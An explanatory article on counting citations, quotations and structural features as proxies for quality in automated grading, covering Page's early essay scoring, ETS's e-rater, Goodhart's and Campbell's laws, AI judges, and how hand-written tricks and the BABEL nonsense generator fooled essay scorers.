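# Citation Density, Quotation Frequency and Structural Compliance as Proxies for Quality in Automated Assessment

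## What is a proxy measure of quality?

A proxy measure of quality is a feature of a text that a grader counts or checks in place of the quality itself. Software now marks student essays, scores research reports written by AI systems, and supplies the scores that developers use to train further AI models. In each of these tasks, it can easily count a text's citations and quotations and check whether the text follows a required structure. Good writing often has these features, but a writer or a machine can also produce them in a poor text.

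Suppose two people each write a report of 20 sentences and 400 words on which desert is the largest on Earth. The first report answers the Sahara and has 16 citations, all to sources that do give the facts cited: the Sahara's area, its rainfall and the countries it crosses. The second report correctly answers Antarctica, which covers about 14 million square kilometres, compared with roughly 9 million for the Sahara. It has two citations, one for the definition of a desert as a region with very little precipitation and one for the size of Antarctica. Software that only counts citations would give the wrong report eight times the score of the right one.

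A milder version of this mismatch occurs in real reports. *ReportBench* (2025) is a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for deep research agents, the AI systems that search many sources and write a cited report. Google's Gemini Deep Research averaged 32.42 references per report on it, and OpenAI Deep Research averaged 9.89. But OpenAI's cited sentences agreed with their sources more often (78.87% of the time, compared with 72.94% for Gemini), and its uncited sentences were also slightly more accurate. The differences in accuracy are modest, but ranking the two systems by number of references would put the less accurate one first.

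### The construct and its three proxies

Test designers use the word construct for the quality they want to measure, such as sound argument or well-supported claims. In the desert example the construct is a correct and well-supported answer. No one can count that directly; somebody has to read the report and know, or look up, which desert is larger. A proxy measure is the countable thing that takes its place. (Ellis Page, who pioneered the scoring of essays by computer in the 1960s, called the first a "trin", for intrinsic variable, and the second a "prox", for approximation.)

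Citation density is the number of citations relative to length:

citation density = citations in the text ÷ sentences in the text

*RWGBench* (Xie, Liu et al., 2026) uses this formula to assess AI-written "related work" sections, which place a research paper among earlier studies, and counts each cited work only once. It treats very low and very high values as faults, because too few citations leave claims unsupported and too many make the argument hard to follow. The human-written sections in its test set averaged 25.3 citations and 687 words, or about 3.7 citations per 100 words. By that standard, the Sahara report, at 4 per 100 words, would look normal, and the Antarctica report, at 0.5, would look like the faulty one.

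Citation density doesn't measure whether citations support the claims they accompany. Citation recall and citation precision do. Recall is the share of claims needing support that are supported by their citations, and precision is the share of citations that support, or are relevant to, the claim they accompany. Some benchmarks use these names for different measures. Xie and colleagues define precision as the share of the cited papers that the human author also cited, and recall as the share of the human author's citations that the AI system found. A system could score well on both and still attach its references to the wrong sentences, so they separately check whether each cited paper's abstract supports the sentence that cites it.

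All of these measures concern the citations a text makes, not the citations it receives from later papers. *DeepSurvey* (2026), which presents an AI system for writing surveys of scientific literature, reports both. Its generated surveys made 2,105 citations in 7,335 sentences, a density of 0.287 per sentence, while the six human-written surveys used for comparison had received between 56 and 576 citations each. A writer can quickly raise a draft's citation density by adding references, but the number of citations a paper receives depends on what other researchers do after publication and grows with time.

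Quotation frequency has two common forms:

quotation frequency = direct quotations ÷ words in the text × 100

or

quotation frequency = words inside quotations ÷ words in the text

The number of quotations per 100 words can change while the share of the text that is quoted stays the same. If a 400-word report on the Sahara has four quotations of 25 words each, it has one quotation per 100 words, and a quarter of its text is quotation. If it has a single block quotation of 100 words instead, a quarter of its text is still quotation, but it has only one quotation per 400 words.

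Structural compliance is how far a text has the required parts, order, headings and format:

structural compliance = requirements met ÷ requirements checked

A checklist in *From Context to Skills* (2026), a paper on how language models learn from the material they receive, requires the first line to match the specified header exactly. All required sections must appear in the right order and with the exact spelling, and a list must have exactly the specified number of bullets. For a reader, these are the wrong things to be strict about, because the check rejects a section headed "Main findings" if the instructions asked for "Findings" but accepts a correctly headed section that reports a false finding.

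Suppose, finally, that the desert reports were required to include a summary, background, findings, a conclusion and a reference list, and that the second writer left out the background and the conclusion and quoted nobody. The two reports then compare as follows.

| Measure | Report that answers "the Sahara" | Report that answers "Antarctica" |
|---|---|---|
| Citation density | 0.8 per sentence | 0.1 per sentence |
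| Quotation frequency | 1 per 100 words | 0 |
| Structural compliance | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

### Three kinds of automated grader

The simplest kind of grader counts features and combines the counts by a fixed formula. In *Scoring Without the Engine*, Bajemon and Rochet (2026) describe one that their company built for web pages, as a cheap substitute for asking AI search engines which pages they would cite. Its eleven components are computed by pattern matching and word statistics, and scoring a typical page takes about 70 milliseconds. The citation component matches web addresses and phrases such as "according to". A page with no match gets 0 out of 100, and a page with a single match gets at least 62. Bajemon and Rochet call this component "effectively a saturating citation count", meaning that each further citation adds less, and they give it a weight of only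 0.019 out of a total of 1. The formula does not take into account whether a cited source exists or agrees with the sentence that cites it.

A second kind of grader learns its weights from human scores. This is the classic design in automated essay scoring, the grading of student writing by software. Human raters mark a set of essays, the software measures features of each one, and a statistical procedure finds the weights that best reproduce the human marks. In the simplest case, linear regression, the result is a formula of this form:

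predicted score = a + b₁ × (first feature) + b₂ × (second feature) + …

*Word Embedding for Response-To-Text Assessment of Evidence* (2019) describes features that Rahimi and colleagues designed for essays about an article the students had read. One is the number of pieces of evidence. Experts list topic words from the article, and the software slides a fixed-size window along the essay and counts the topics whose words appear in the window. Another is word count, which the designers kept as a fallback because longer essays tend to get higher marks. The learned weights show which features went along with high marks in the training essays, but not why the raters gave those marks. An essay that gets the article's point backwards still earns credit for mentioning the topic.

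The newest kind is the AI judge, a language model that scores a text against a rubric, which is a list of criteria, usually with weights. *DeepSurvey* used a language model to mark each survey from 1 to 10 on eleven criteria, including readability, comprehensiveness and critical analysis. It averaged the marks within three groups, then combined the averages with weights of 0.4 for core quality, 0.2 for writing and 0.4 for depth. Rubrics can also be long lists of small items. The general rubric in *Dr. Bench* (2025), another benchmark for deep research agents, has 48 yes-or-no items worth 73 points, across seven areas that include structure, citation quality and consistent formatting.

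Unlike the other two kinds of grader, an AI judge can in principle read the Sahara report and mark it wrong. Whether it does so depends on the model's knowledge and on the rubric, which can itself reward citation counts. *DEER* (2025), also a benchmark for research reports, scores both the accuracy of claims and the number of citations. A report gets 1 point for up to ten valid citations, 2 points for eleven to twenty, and so on up to 10 points for 91 or more. Only citations that support their claims count, which guards against padding with irrelevant sources. But the count isn't adjusted for length, so a longer report has more room to collect points. The Sahara report would also get 2 points, because all 16 of its citations support the sentences they stand in, while the correct report would get 1.

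### Reliability and validity

A grader is reliable if it gives the same text the same score each time, and valid if the score measures what it is meant to measure. Software that counts features is almost automatically reliable. Bajemon and Rochet's page score, for example, is identical on every run with the same software versions. They compared the score with the pages that AI search engines had cited and found a rank correlation of 0.11, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical order. The score is therefore highly reliable but only weakly valid as a predictor of citation.

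Bajemon and Rochet also show why better counting would not help much. Their software never receives the user's question, so it always ranks any two pages in the same order. If one page is the better source for 60 questions out of 100 and the other for the remaining 40, even the best fixed order is wrong 40 times. Models that did receive the question reached correlations of about 0.4. Bajemon and Rochet conclude that such a score can serve as a general quality filter but should not be presented as a predictor of citation. That is a fair reading of the numbers, but it changes the construct, and the new claim needs its own evidence. They follow a tradition that Cronbach and Meehl began in psychology in 1955, in which a test's designer must argue that its score measures what it is supposed to measure.

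Even reliability takes some work with AI judges. *DeepSurvey* tested four judge set-ups by having each score the same surveys several times. The most consistent, a model that gave scores without explaining them, had a standard deviation of 0.020 points, compared with 0.077 when the same model had to explain its scores. *DeepSurvey* used the more consistent set-up, partly for that reason and partly for its low cost, and argues that differences between systems would then reflect real quality and not noise. Repeated scoring can rule out noise, but it can't show that the scores reflect quality, because a judge that favours long reference lists will favour them in every run.

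Evidence of validity has to come from outside the score. *DeepSurvey* compared its judge with human experts, who saw two surveys at a time and chose the better one or called a tie. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Agreement between the judge and the experts averaged 0.65, compared with 0.70 among the experts themselves. This is good evidence that the judge shares the experts' preferences, but it is evidence that the judge measures quality only to the extent that the experts were judging quality.

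A proxy can also lose validity. An older scoring scheme for surveys, from a system called AutoSurvey, correlated with human judgement at up to 0.54. When *DeepSurvey* applied the same scheme to the output of both systems, each scored 5 out of 5 for coverage, structure and relevance. The scores were perfectly consistent but no longer distinguished the two systems.

One way to protect validity is to make the AI judge look for other explanations of a high mark. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) includes a prompt that does this for stories by sixth-grade pupils. The judge must find evidence in the story, match it to a score in the rubric and justify the match. Before finalizing the score, it must check whether something other than writing proficiency could explain the evidence. The prompt lists two possibilities, copying from the source text and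 length.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

So far the writers have had no reason to care how the grader works. Two well-known "laws" describe what happens when they do. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply, because the measure they chose had until then moved in step with inflation. In most cases the relationship broke down once the measure became a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975 that a regular pattern in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives this as the original wording. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a post on a central-banking blog written in Goodhart's voice, says the remark began as "a humorous, throwaway line".

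The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart, wrote the familiar version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) points out. She used it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an essay on the auditing of British universities, and drew on Keith Hoskin, who had put the idea in similar words a year earlier. Her version is broader than Goodhart's, since it covers any measure and any target, and more absolute, since Goodhart spoke of a tendency. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) works out mathematically when aiming at a measure is useless and when it does harm.

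Campbell's law comes from the American psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how governments evaluate social programmes. In a 1976 paper, Campbell argued that the more a society uses a numerical indicator to make decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt the indicator, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. Earlier versions go back to 1969, so Campbell has a good claim to have preceded Goodhart. The second half of the law goes further than Goodhart's remark because it covers damage to the work itself as well as to the measurement.

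Campbell called the evidence mostly anecdotal, but one of the cases resembles the grading of texts. In an experiment in Texarkana, private contractors taught disadvantaged children for a fee that depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test, and they taught the children the answers to test questions. Campbell still thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that they lost this value when the score became the goal. The same condition applies to the 3.7 citations per 100 words in the papers that Xie and colleagues collected. Those papers were not written to reach a citation density, so the figure is a poor guide to what the same density means in a text written to reach it.

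## Why are surface features so easy to score automatically?

Citations, quotation marks and headings are surface features, which software can find without knowing what a text means. Kaplan, Wolff and colleagues (1998), in *Scoring Essays Automatically Using Surface Features*, apply the term both to plain counts, such as the number of words in an essay, and to features of the language, such as the number of grammatical errors. Here is an imaginary paragraph of exactly 100 words, with three imaginary sources:

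> Planting street trees is a cheap way to cool a city. Marsh (2014) found that trees lower summer air temperatures by four degrees. According to Okoro (2018), shaded homes also use less electricity, because their owners run the air conditioning for fewer hours. However, young trees need regular watering, and Lindqvist (2020) warns that "a neglected sapling gives no shade to anyone for years". Cities should therefore budget for care as well as planting, and should choose species that survive dry summers. In conclusion, street trees are worth their cost if somebody waters them until their roots are deep.

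A program can find the citations by looking for a capitalised word followed by a year in brackets. There are three. It finds the sentences by splitting the text at full stops, which gives six:

citation density = 3 citations ÷ 6 sentences = 0.5 per sentence

For the quotation, it counts the words between the quotation marks:

quotation frequency = 10 quoted words ÷ 100 words = 10%

The structure score needs a list of requirements. Suppose the assignment asks for a heading, five to eight sentences, a first sentence that names the topic, a word of contrast such as "however", and a last sentence that begins with "In conclusion". The paragraph has everything except the heading:

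structural compliance = 4 requirements met ÷ 5 requirements checked = 80%

None of these steps requires knowledge of trees, and the results would stay the same if the second sentence said forty degrees instead of four.

### Checking one citation

To check whether Marsh (2014) supports that second sentence, a teacher has to find the source, read it, work out what the sentence claims and judge whether the source backs that claim.

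The search for a cited source can itself fail, because a surname and a year may match several publications, and the right one may be behind a paywall. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had professional annotators check claims from AI answers against web pages collected in advance. They excluded PDF files because documents of dozens of pages would have cost too much to read, and the annotators did not use pages that required a login or payment. Much of the literature that research reports cite is in PDF files or behind a login or paywall.

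Reading takes time and sometimes expertise. In *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025), annotators who compared Wikipedia sentences with their cited sources could tick a box if a source was too technical for them to judge. The annotators for *Fact or Fiction* (2020), a collection of scientific claims, read only abstracts, partly because earlier attempts to annotate whole papers had produced low agreement. An abstract is quicker to read, but it may leave out a detail such as Marsh's four degrees, which might appear only in a table in the paper.

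Then the teacher has to interpret the claim. "Trees lower summer air temperatures by four degrees" could refer to the air under a single tree or the average for a whole city, at midday or over the whole day. It may also be unclear how much of the text a citation covers. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) points out that a citation placed after two statements may be meant for both or only for the last.

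Suppose, finally, that Marsh measured pavements in one city and found that the shaded ones were four degrees cooler at midday. The source then mentions the trees, the summer and the four degrees, but Marsh didn't measure the air. Liu and colleagues asked annotators whether a citation gave full, partial or no support. This source doesn't give full support, but one careful checker might choose "partial" and another "none". In their study, two annotators gave the same answer more than 82% of the time on every question. *VeriTrail* (2025), a paper on detecting unsupported claims in AI output, attributes some disagreement between annotators to errors and some to reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence.

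Bajemon and Rochet's software could score more than 2,500 web pages in the roughly three minutes that an annotator took to judge one claim in the study by Niwa and colleagues. Each of those judgements cost $2.50. Three annotators judged every claim, so each claim cost $7.50, and the full set of 1,952 claims took 294 hours of work. The annotators were deciding whether claims were true, with candidate pages already in front of them, so these figures are only a rough guide to the time and money needed to check a text's own citations. Liu and colleagues paid $1.00 for each AI answer with citations, which took about four minutes to assess, including rating how fluent and useful it was. At three minutes per reference, checking every reference in an average Gemini Deep Research report once would take a person over an hour and a half.

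A language model can read and judge more cheaply than a person, but it still needs the source and can make mistakes at the same points. Niwa and colleagues tested six models. All were less accurate on claims that directly answered the user's question than on supplementary ones, and their scores dropped when they had to find the relevant content in longer or multiple sources.

### Page's trins and proxes

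A count takes little computation, gives the same result every time, and is easy to explain. If a pupil asks why a paragraph got 80% for structure, the teacher can answer that it had no heading. In *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) rank scoring methods by transparency, with human raters using a rubric first, formulas built from hand-made features second, and language models given only a prompt last.

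Counts are useful for scoring because they correlate with human grades, as Ellis Page showed in 1966. He wanted to reduce English teachers' marking and give pupils quick comments on their drafts. He thought nobody understood a teacher's judgement well enough to program it, so the computer should aim to reproduce the grade rather than the reasoning behind it.

Apt word choice was one of the qualities, called trins, that interested teachers. The proportion of uncommon words served as a countable stand-in for it, called a prox. The link is plausible because a writer who knows many rare words is more likely to find the precise one, but it is only a tendency.

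The 1966 study measured 32 features in 276 essays by high school students. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani (2020) report in *Automated Evaluation of Writing* that the multiple correlation between the computer's scores and the average human score was 0.65 after adjustment. A multiple correlation measures how well the best weighted combination of features predicts the grades, with 1 for perfect prediction. Its square is the share of the variation in grades that the features account for, here about 42%, which was impressive for a computer of the time.

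Page, in *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays*, a report from 1967, lists the proxes used in a trial with 272 essays. At least four teachers had judged each essay. These are some of the correlations with their judgements:

| Prox | Correlation with teachers' judgements |
|---|---|
| Variation in word length | 0.53 |
| Average word length | 0.51 |
| Number of common words | −0.48 |
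| Number of commas | 0.34 |
| Length of essay in words | 0.32 |
| Number of quotation marks | 0.11 |
| Number of paragraphs | 0.06 |
| Title present | 0.04 |

Vocabulary contributed most to the prediction, while quotation marks, paragraphs and titles added very little. Together, the 30 proxes reached a multiple correlation of 0.71. Page then fitted the weights on half of the essays and had the computer grade the other 138. He printed the correlations among five judges, four humans and the computer, without saying which was the computer. They ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and no judge stood out.

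Page's programs largely ignored word order, so scrambling an essay would have barely changed its counts. The method worked because the pupils had no reason to write for a computer, and those who used longer and rarer words tended to write well. Decades later, Page was fitting a newer program to 1,014 graded essays, and he told Education Week (1995) that the proxes "do a good job".

### E-rater's features and weights

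The US-based Educational Testing Service (ETS) developed Page's idea into e-rater, a program that scores essays for tests such as the GRE, a graduate admissions test. Page had looked for any countable feature that might predict a grade, whereas the designers of systems like e-rater start from the rubric for human raters and build features to represent its parts. Under the rubric for the GRE essay on a general issue, a high-scoring essay takes a clear and insightful position, gives compelling reasons or examples, is logically organized, uses effective vocabulary and varied sentences, and shows a good command of grammar and usage.

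Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, list the features of two versions of the program. The 2014 version had nine:

- grammar errors
- usage errors
- errors in mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation
- organization
- development
- vocabulary sophistication
- lexical complexity
- correct use of prepositions and of words that usually go together
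- sentence variety

The 2016 version added measures of overall grammaticality, coherence and how well the essay uses source material. Some of these features are close to the rubric's criteria. A program can look for grammar errors much as a strict reader would, although it will miss some and wrongly flag others. The two vocabulary features derive from Page's proxes. None of the features measures whether the writer's position is insightful or the reasons are sound.

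E-rater's weights come from linear regression on human scores. In its usual form, least squares, regression chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

total error = sum over all training essays of (human score − predicted score)²

Squaring the differences makes one large miss count for more than several small ones. Once the program has the weights, it can score any number of new essays without a human rater. More complex models often predict human scores better, but with a regression, a testing company can show how much each feature contributed to a score. Beigman Klebanov and Madnani give this as the reason e-rater and some other systems for high-stakes tests still used regression in 2020.

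Cahill and colleagues, two of whom worked at ETS, acknowledge that e-rater's features approximate what human raters consider, and that such systems can be tricked, including by the computer-generated nonsense essays that gave their paper its title.

### The limits of agreement with human graders

Developers usually defend a scoring program by showing that its scores agree with those of human graders. This agreement is useful, but a formula can match the graders' scores perfectly and still measure something other than what the graders were judging.

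Imagine graders who mark only the strength of the argument and pay no attention to citations. In the training essays, every strong argument gets 5 points and happens to come with three citations, while every weak argument gets 3 points and comes with one. If the program can count only citations, regression will find this formula:

predicted score = 2 + 1 × (number of citations)

Suppose a formula that counts citations gives every training essay exactly the graders' score. A pupil then hands in a weak argument with three citations. The formula gives it 5 points, but the graders would have given it 3. Testing the formula on more essays like the training ones would not have revealed the problem, because citations and good arguments always occurred together in those essays.

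In 1966, 32 English teachers rated 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. Page tried to predict all five ratings from the same 30 proxes, such as counts of commas, dashes and long words. The multiple correlation was 0.69 for mechanics, which commas and spelling errors might well reveal, and 0.71 for creativity. The proxes are unlikely to have detected creativity itself. Creative pupils may also have had large vocabularies, or the teachers' general impression of an essay may have influenced all five ratings. Page was more optimistic, concluding that creativity seemed no harder for the computer than the other traits once he had corrected for the teachers' inconsistency. The correlations alone don't show which interpretation is right.

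Recent evidence also shows that models can agree with human markers on a mark but not on the reasons for it. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash on marking 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. At Cambridge, the rank correlation between the best model's marks and the human marks was 0.67, within the range of 0.47 to 0.93 that earlier studies found between human markers. But of the 33 writing features measured, such as word count, readability and vocabulary, 27 correlated more strongly with the models' combined mark at Cambridge than with the human mark.

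Across all three universities, these features and the choice of university explained 38.5% of the variation in the combined AI marks and 11.1% of the variation in the human marks. Part of the difference arises because averaging three models removes some of the noise, but the figure for single models was still between 32% and 36.5%. Each assignment also had only one official mark, and any inconsistency in those marks would make them harder to predict. Such inconsistency can't easily explain why more complex sentences went with higher AI marks but had no detectable relation to human ones.

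Agreement can also be high because most essays are easy to score. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French essays, separately examined the essays on which human raters agreed only weakly. For these, the models still relied on linguistic features, while the human raters seemed to use other information as well. An average over all the essays would hide this difference.

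Human graders also differ in what they count as good writing. In a 1961 study that Beigman Klebanov and Madnani describe, 53 readers from fields such as law, business and the sciences sorted student essays by their own standards of merit. The researchers found five schools of thought, which gave priority to ideas, form, flavour, mechanics or wording. A program whose scores match the average of such readers may not apply the standards of any of them.

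For these reasons, Casabianca and colleagues treat agreement with human ratings as one kind of evidence among several. They also want experts to inspect the features and weights, examine essays at every score level, and check how the system handles unusual essays, such as those that copy the question. They want evidence that the scores correlate sensibly with other tests, and a review of the consequences of using them. Most of this again requires people to read and understand the essays, an expense that automated scoring was supposed to save.

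### Yes-or-no criteria for AI judges

Rubrics of yes-or-no criteria, such as the 48 items in *Dr. Bench*, suit AI judges for much the same reasons that counts suited Page's computer. Each answer is one word, so the judge can go through a long list with little computation. With only two answers to choose from, it has less room to vary between runs than on a scale from 0 to 100. The list of failed items also serves as an explanation for the writer, which partly makes up for a prompted language model's lack of transparency. In ordinary writing, texts that meet many of the criteria also tend to be better.

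Broad criteria are harder to apply. Giving the models a university's full rubric helped none of them in Corsi and colleagues' study, and Gemini's average error grew by 1.26 marks. Gemini did better when it scored one criterion at a time, while Claude did better when it first chose a degree class and then a mark within it. Splitting up the rubric is therefore worth trying, but it doesn't help every model.

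Surface features are easy to score automatically because an AI judge can check them using only the text being assessed. For example, it can answer "Does the paragraph cite at least three sources?" from the paragraph alone. "Does Marsh (2014) support the second sentence?" looks equally simple in a rubric, but the judge needs Marsh's study to check, and it can still output "yes" without it. A designer who keeps only the items that judges answer quickly and consistently is likely to keep the question about the number of sources and drop the one about Marsh.

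## What happened when essay-scoring machines were given nonsense?

E-rater agreed well with human raters on sincere essays. Wendler and Bridgeman (2014), in *The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test*, describe an ETS study of about 1,700 prospective graduate students in which the program came within one point of a human rater 93% of the time, on a scale from 1 to 6. Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2001), in *Stumping E-Rater*, tested the program on essays written to mislead it.

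### The 2001 challenge to e-rater

The researchers invited students, linguistics professors and some of ETS's assessment specialists to take part, and explained to them how e-rater worked and which cue words it looked for. For each of two questions, a writer had to produce one essay that e-rater would score higher than it deserved and one that it would score lower. In all, 27 people wrote 63 essays. Two trained readers, who did not know what each writer was attempting, marked the essays by the usual GRE criteria, and the researchers compared their average score with e-rater's.

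The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of the essays, and it overrated 26 of them. It overrated six of those by only half a point, but eight by two points or more. The writers had less success getting scores that were too low, managing it in 10 of 24 attempts. Across all the essays, e-rater was within one point of the readers about 65% of the time, while the readers were within one point of each other 92% of the time.

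The figure of 26 may slightly overstate how well the tricks worked. The e-rater of that time rarely gave very high or very low scores, so a bad essay with no tricks in it could also score higher than it deserved.

Repetition produced the largest gaps. Some writers pasted in the same paragraphs several times. Others repeated one paragraph but gave it a new first sentence, changed a few key words and reordered the remaining sentences. E-rater also overrated illogical or rambling essays if they used relevant vocabulary and complex sentences. *Machine Scoring Fails the Test*, a 2013 position statement by the US National Council of Teachers of English, adds that some essays got a 6 from e-rater for using key phrases from the question and agreeing with it, although the task was to analyse it. E-rater underrated some essays with subtle transitions between ideas or frequent literary allusions. A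 program that looks for cue words such as "however" may miss a transition that a reader can follow without them.

Powers and colleagues warned that e-rater might score essays inaccurately if it were the only scorer in a high-stakes test. ETS then added filters for off-topic and repetitive essays. *Stumping e-rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2014), a later summary of the study, reports that essays with this kind of repetition now go directly to human raters and get no e-rater score. ETS began using e-rater alongside human raters on real GRE essays in 2008.

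### The BABEL generator

The writers in the 2001 study composed their essays by hand. In 2014 Les Perelman, a former director of writing programmes at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and three undergraduates, Louis Sobel, Damien Jiang and Milo Beckman, built a program to generate essays automatically. They called it the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, and wanted to show that a meaningless text could get a high score if it had the right proxies. Perelman (2020) says in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that they built it in four weeks, meeting once a week and working largely from ETS's published description of e-rater's features.

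The user enters one to three keywords, and BABEL returns an essay. BABEL is based on the Dada Engine, a program that produces random text from a grammar, or set of rules for building sentences. The openings of two essays show roughly how this works. An essay on education begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Another begins, "Theatre on proclamations will always be an experience of human life." Both sentences have the same frame: a topic word, a phrase beginning with "on", the words "will always be" and a grand phrase about humanity. BABEL fills such frames with long, rare words and adds transitions such as "additionally". The resulting text is mostly grammatical, but e-rater apparently overlooked its mistakes in articles and prepositions.

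Perelman paid to submit 38 essays from the BABEL nonsense generator to Score It Now, ETS's practice site for the GRE. Each of the 19 pairs had one essay arguing a position and one analysing somebody else's argument. None scored below 4, and 16 got the top score of 6. BABEL essays also got high scores from the three other scoring programs the group could try. Pearson had refused in 2012 to give Perelman access to its Intelligent Essay Assessor, a major competitor.

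The formula ETS had chosen for scoring sincere essays helps to explain these scores. Two of e-rater's possible features compare an essay's vocabulary with that of high-scoring and low-scoring essays on the same question. In a test reported in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, scores from a formula with these features correlated at 0.80 with a human rater's scores on the GRE essay about a general issue, compared with 0.79 for a general formula without them. For the essay analysing an argument, the correlations were 0.79 and 0.76. ETS adopted the general formula, which can score a new question without fresh training.

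The researchers inferred that human raters had given little weight to content. But nearly all test takers presumably wrote about the assigned topic, so the comparison could not show how well the content features would detect nonsense.

### Essay length

Of the 16 BABEL essays that got the top score of 6, 14 had between 950 and 999 words. The program normally produced about 500 words, because some of the other scoring programs had that limit. E-rater accepted up to 1,000, so Perelman made longer essays by generating two texts from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs at random. He does not give the lengths of the other 22 essays, so these figures do not show how much length affected the scores.

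Scores can reasonably rise with length, because people who write well also tend to write more in a timed test. Cahill and colleagues note that scoring models often pick up this link, and Perelman argues that it is built into e-rater's formula. By his account, the program calculates organization and development from the number of discourse elements, roughly paragraphs, and their average length. An essay could then gain on both features by having more and longer paragraphs.

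Perelman also recounts a story from Mark Shermis, a prominent supporter of automated scoring, who ran Lincoln's Gettysburg Address through several early programs and got only 2s and 3s. The low marks are less absurd than they sound, because the speech has 271 words and was not written to answer an exam question. ETS's own research is better evidence. A study comparing e-rater with human raters, summarized in Wendler and Bridgeman's collection, suggested that the program tends to overvalue long essays, is too lenient on grammatical errors and occasionally undervalues content.

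Dividing a count by length stops repetition from inflating it. If the 100-word paragraph about street trees were pasted in twice, the number of citations would rise from three to six, but citation density would stay at 0.5 per sentence and quotation frequency at 10%. Adding three more invented references to the original six sentences would still double citation density.

### ETS's detector

ETS responded to BABEL with a system for detecting its essays. Cahill and colleagues generated more than 100,000 BABEL essays on 100 questions from five writing tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5, and none triggered its existing warnings. The 2016 version was somewhat stricter on some tasks, but Cahill and colleagues acknowledge that the scores were still much too high.

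The BABEL essays had unusual feature values. On vocabulary sophistication, their values did not overlap at all with those of sincere essays. But e-rater's regression formula multiplies each value by its weight, however unusual the value is, so an essay still gets credit for using more rare words than any student would. A program that checked for this excess could easily recognize a BABEL essay.

Cahill and colleagues used e-rater's features to train a classifier to distinguish BABEL essays from sincere essays that had received similar e-rater scores. The classifier was a random forest, in which many small decision trees each vote on the answer. It correctly classified all 41,260 essays that it had not seen in training, of which 21,851 were BABEL essays and 19,409 were sincere.

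A detector should also avoid flagging honest students' work, so the researchers ran it on 434,656 responses from real tests. They report in the abstract that it flagged 76, but their breakdown by task adds up to 90, with 76 from just one task. Either total is roughly one response in 5,000. Human raters had judged almost all the flagged responses unscorable or given them a 1, and none had scored above a 2. ETS would send a flagged essay to a second human rater in a high-stakes test, and could report a score of 0 on a practice site with no human raters.

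This is strong evidence that ETS can catch BABEL without harming sincere writers. It says less about other kinds of nonsense, because the classifier learned from BABEL's own output. Cahill and colleagues therefore also tried a more general measure, lexical-semantic cohesion, which estimates how closely the words of an essay are related:

cohesion = average similarity in meaning over all pairs of content words

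To compare two words, the software represents each as a list of 300 numbers, derived from the words that appear near it in a huge collection of news articles. In one task from a graduate admissions test, sincere essays averaged 0.126 for cohesion and BABEL essays 0.096. In four of the five tasks, the most cohesive BABEL essays were only as cohesive as the least cohesive sincere ones. In the fifth, where English learners summarized and compared two sources, the two groups overlapped considerably, and a cut-off strict enough to catch most of the nonsense would also have caught many genuine essays.

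### Coached students and rarer words

Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because nobody can run BABEL in an exam room. But a student can memorize long words and practise padding sentences, and Perelman thinks e-rater would almost certainly miss this. He argues that if machines score important tests, teachers will have to teach such tricks, and students who can pay for coaching will benefit most.

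Students were coached in this way before e-rater existed. Perelman cites a 1983 account of placement essays at Brooklyn College, in which a whole batch of students had used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order, paragraph by paragraph. The human readers noticed, but Perelman worries that a program would reward the connecting words.

Perelman's best evidence comes from ETS. On the GRE issue essay, e-rater scored test takers from mainland China 0.60 standard deviations higher than human raters did. ETS researchers suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, since many have students memorize large chunks of well-written text. A human rater may notice that such a passage is slightly off topic, while e-rater rewards its grammar and structure. Perelman also suggests that e-rater misses many of the article errors made by native speakers of Mandarin. But Wendler and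 Bridgeman report no such gap for Taiwan, where Mandarin is also spoken. That makes coaching the more plausible explanation, although the researchers did not test it directly.

ETS also has evidence that points the other way. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 experiment by Bejar, Flor and others, who imitated a student using a memorized list of impressive synonyms. Their software randomly chose up to 5% of the words in real GRE essays and replaced them with longer, rarer ones. Between 80% and 90% of the e-rater scores did not change.

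Perelman objects that 5% is very little, only 10 words in a 200-word essay. The experiment shows that a modest list of fancy words is usually a waste of effort, but it does not test a student who also writes twice as much and fills the space with memorized sentences. BABEL does all of this at once, but it is too extreme to represent that student. The effect of thorough coaching lies somewhere between the two results, and neither experiment measures it.

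One real essay flagged by the BABEL detector suggests that some test takers swap words on a larger scale. It calls a reading passage about flatworms the "perusing" section and says the worms have no "characteristic predators", apparently meaning natural ones. It is also full of spelling mistakes. A single essay cannot show how common the practice is. Human raters gave nearly all the flagged essays the lowest marks.

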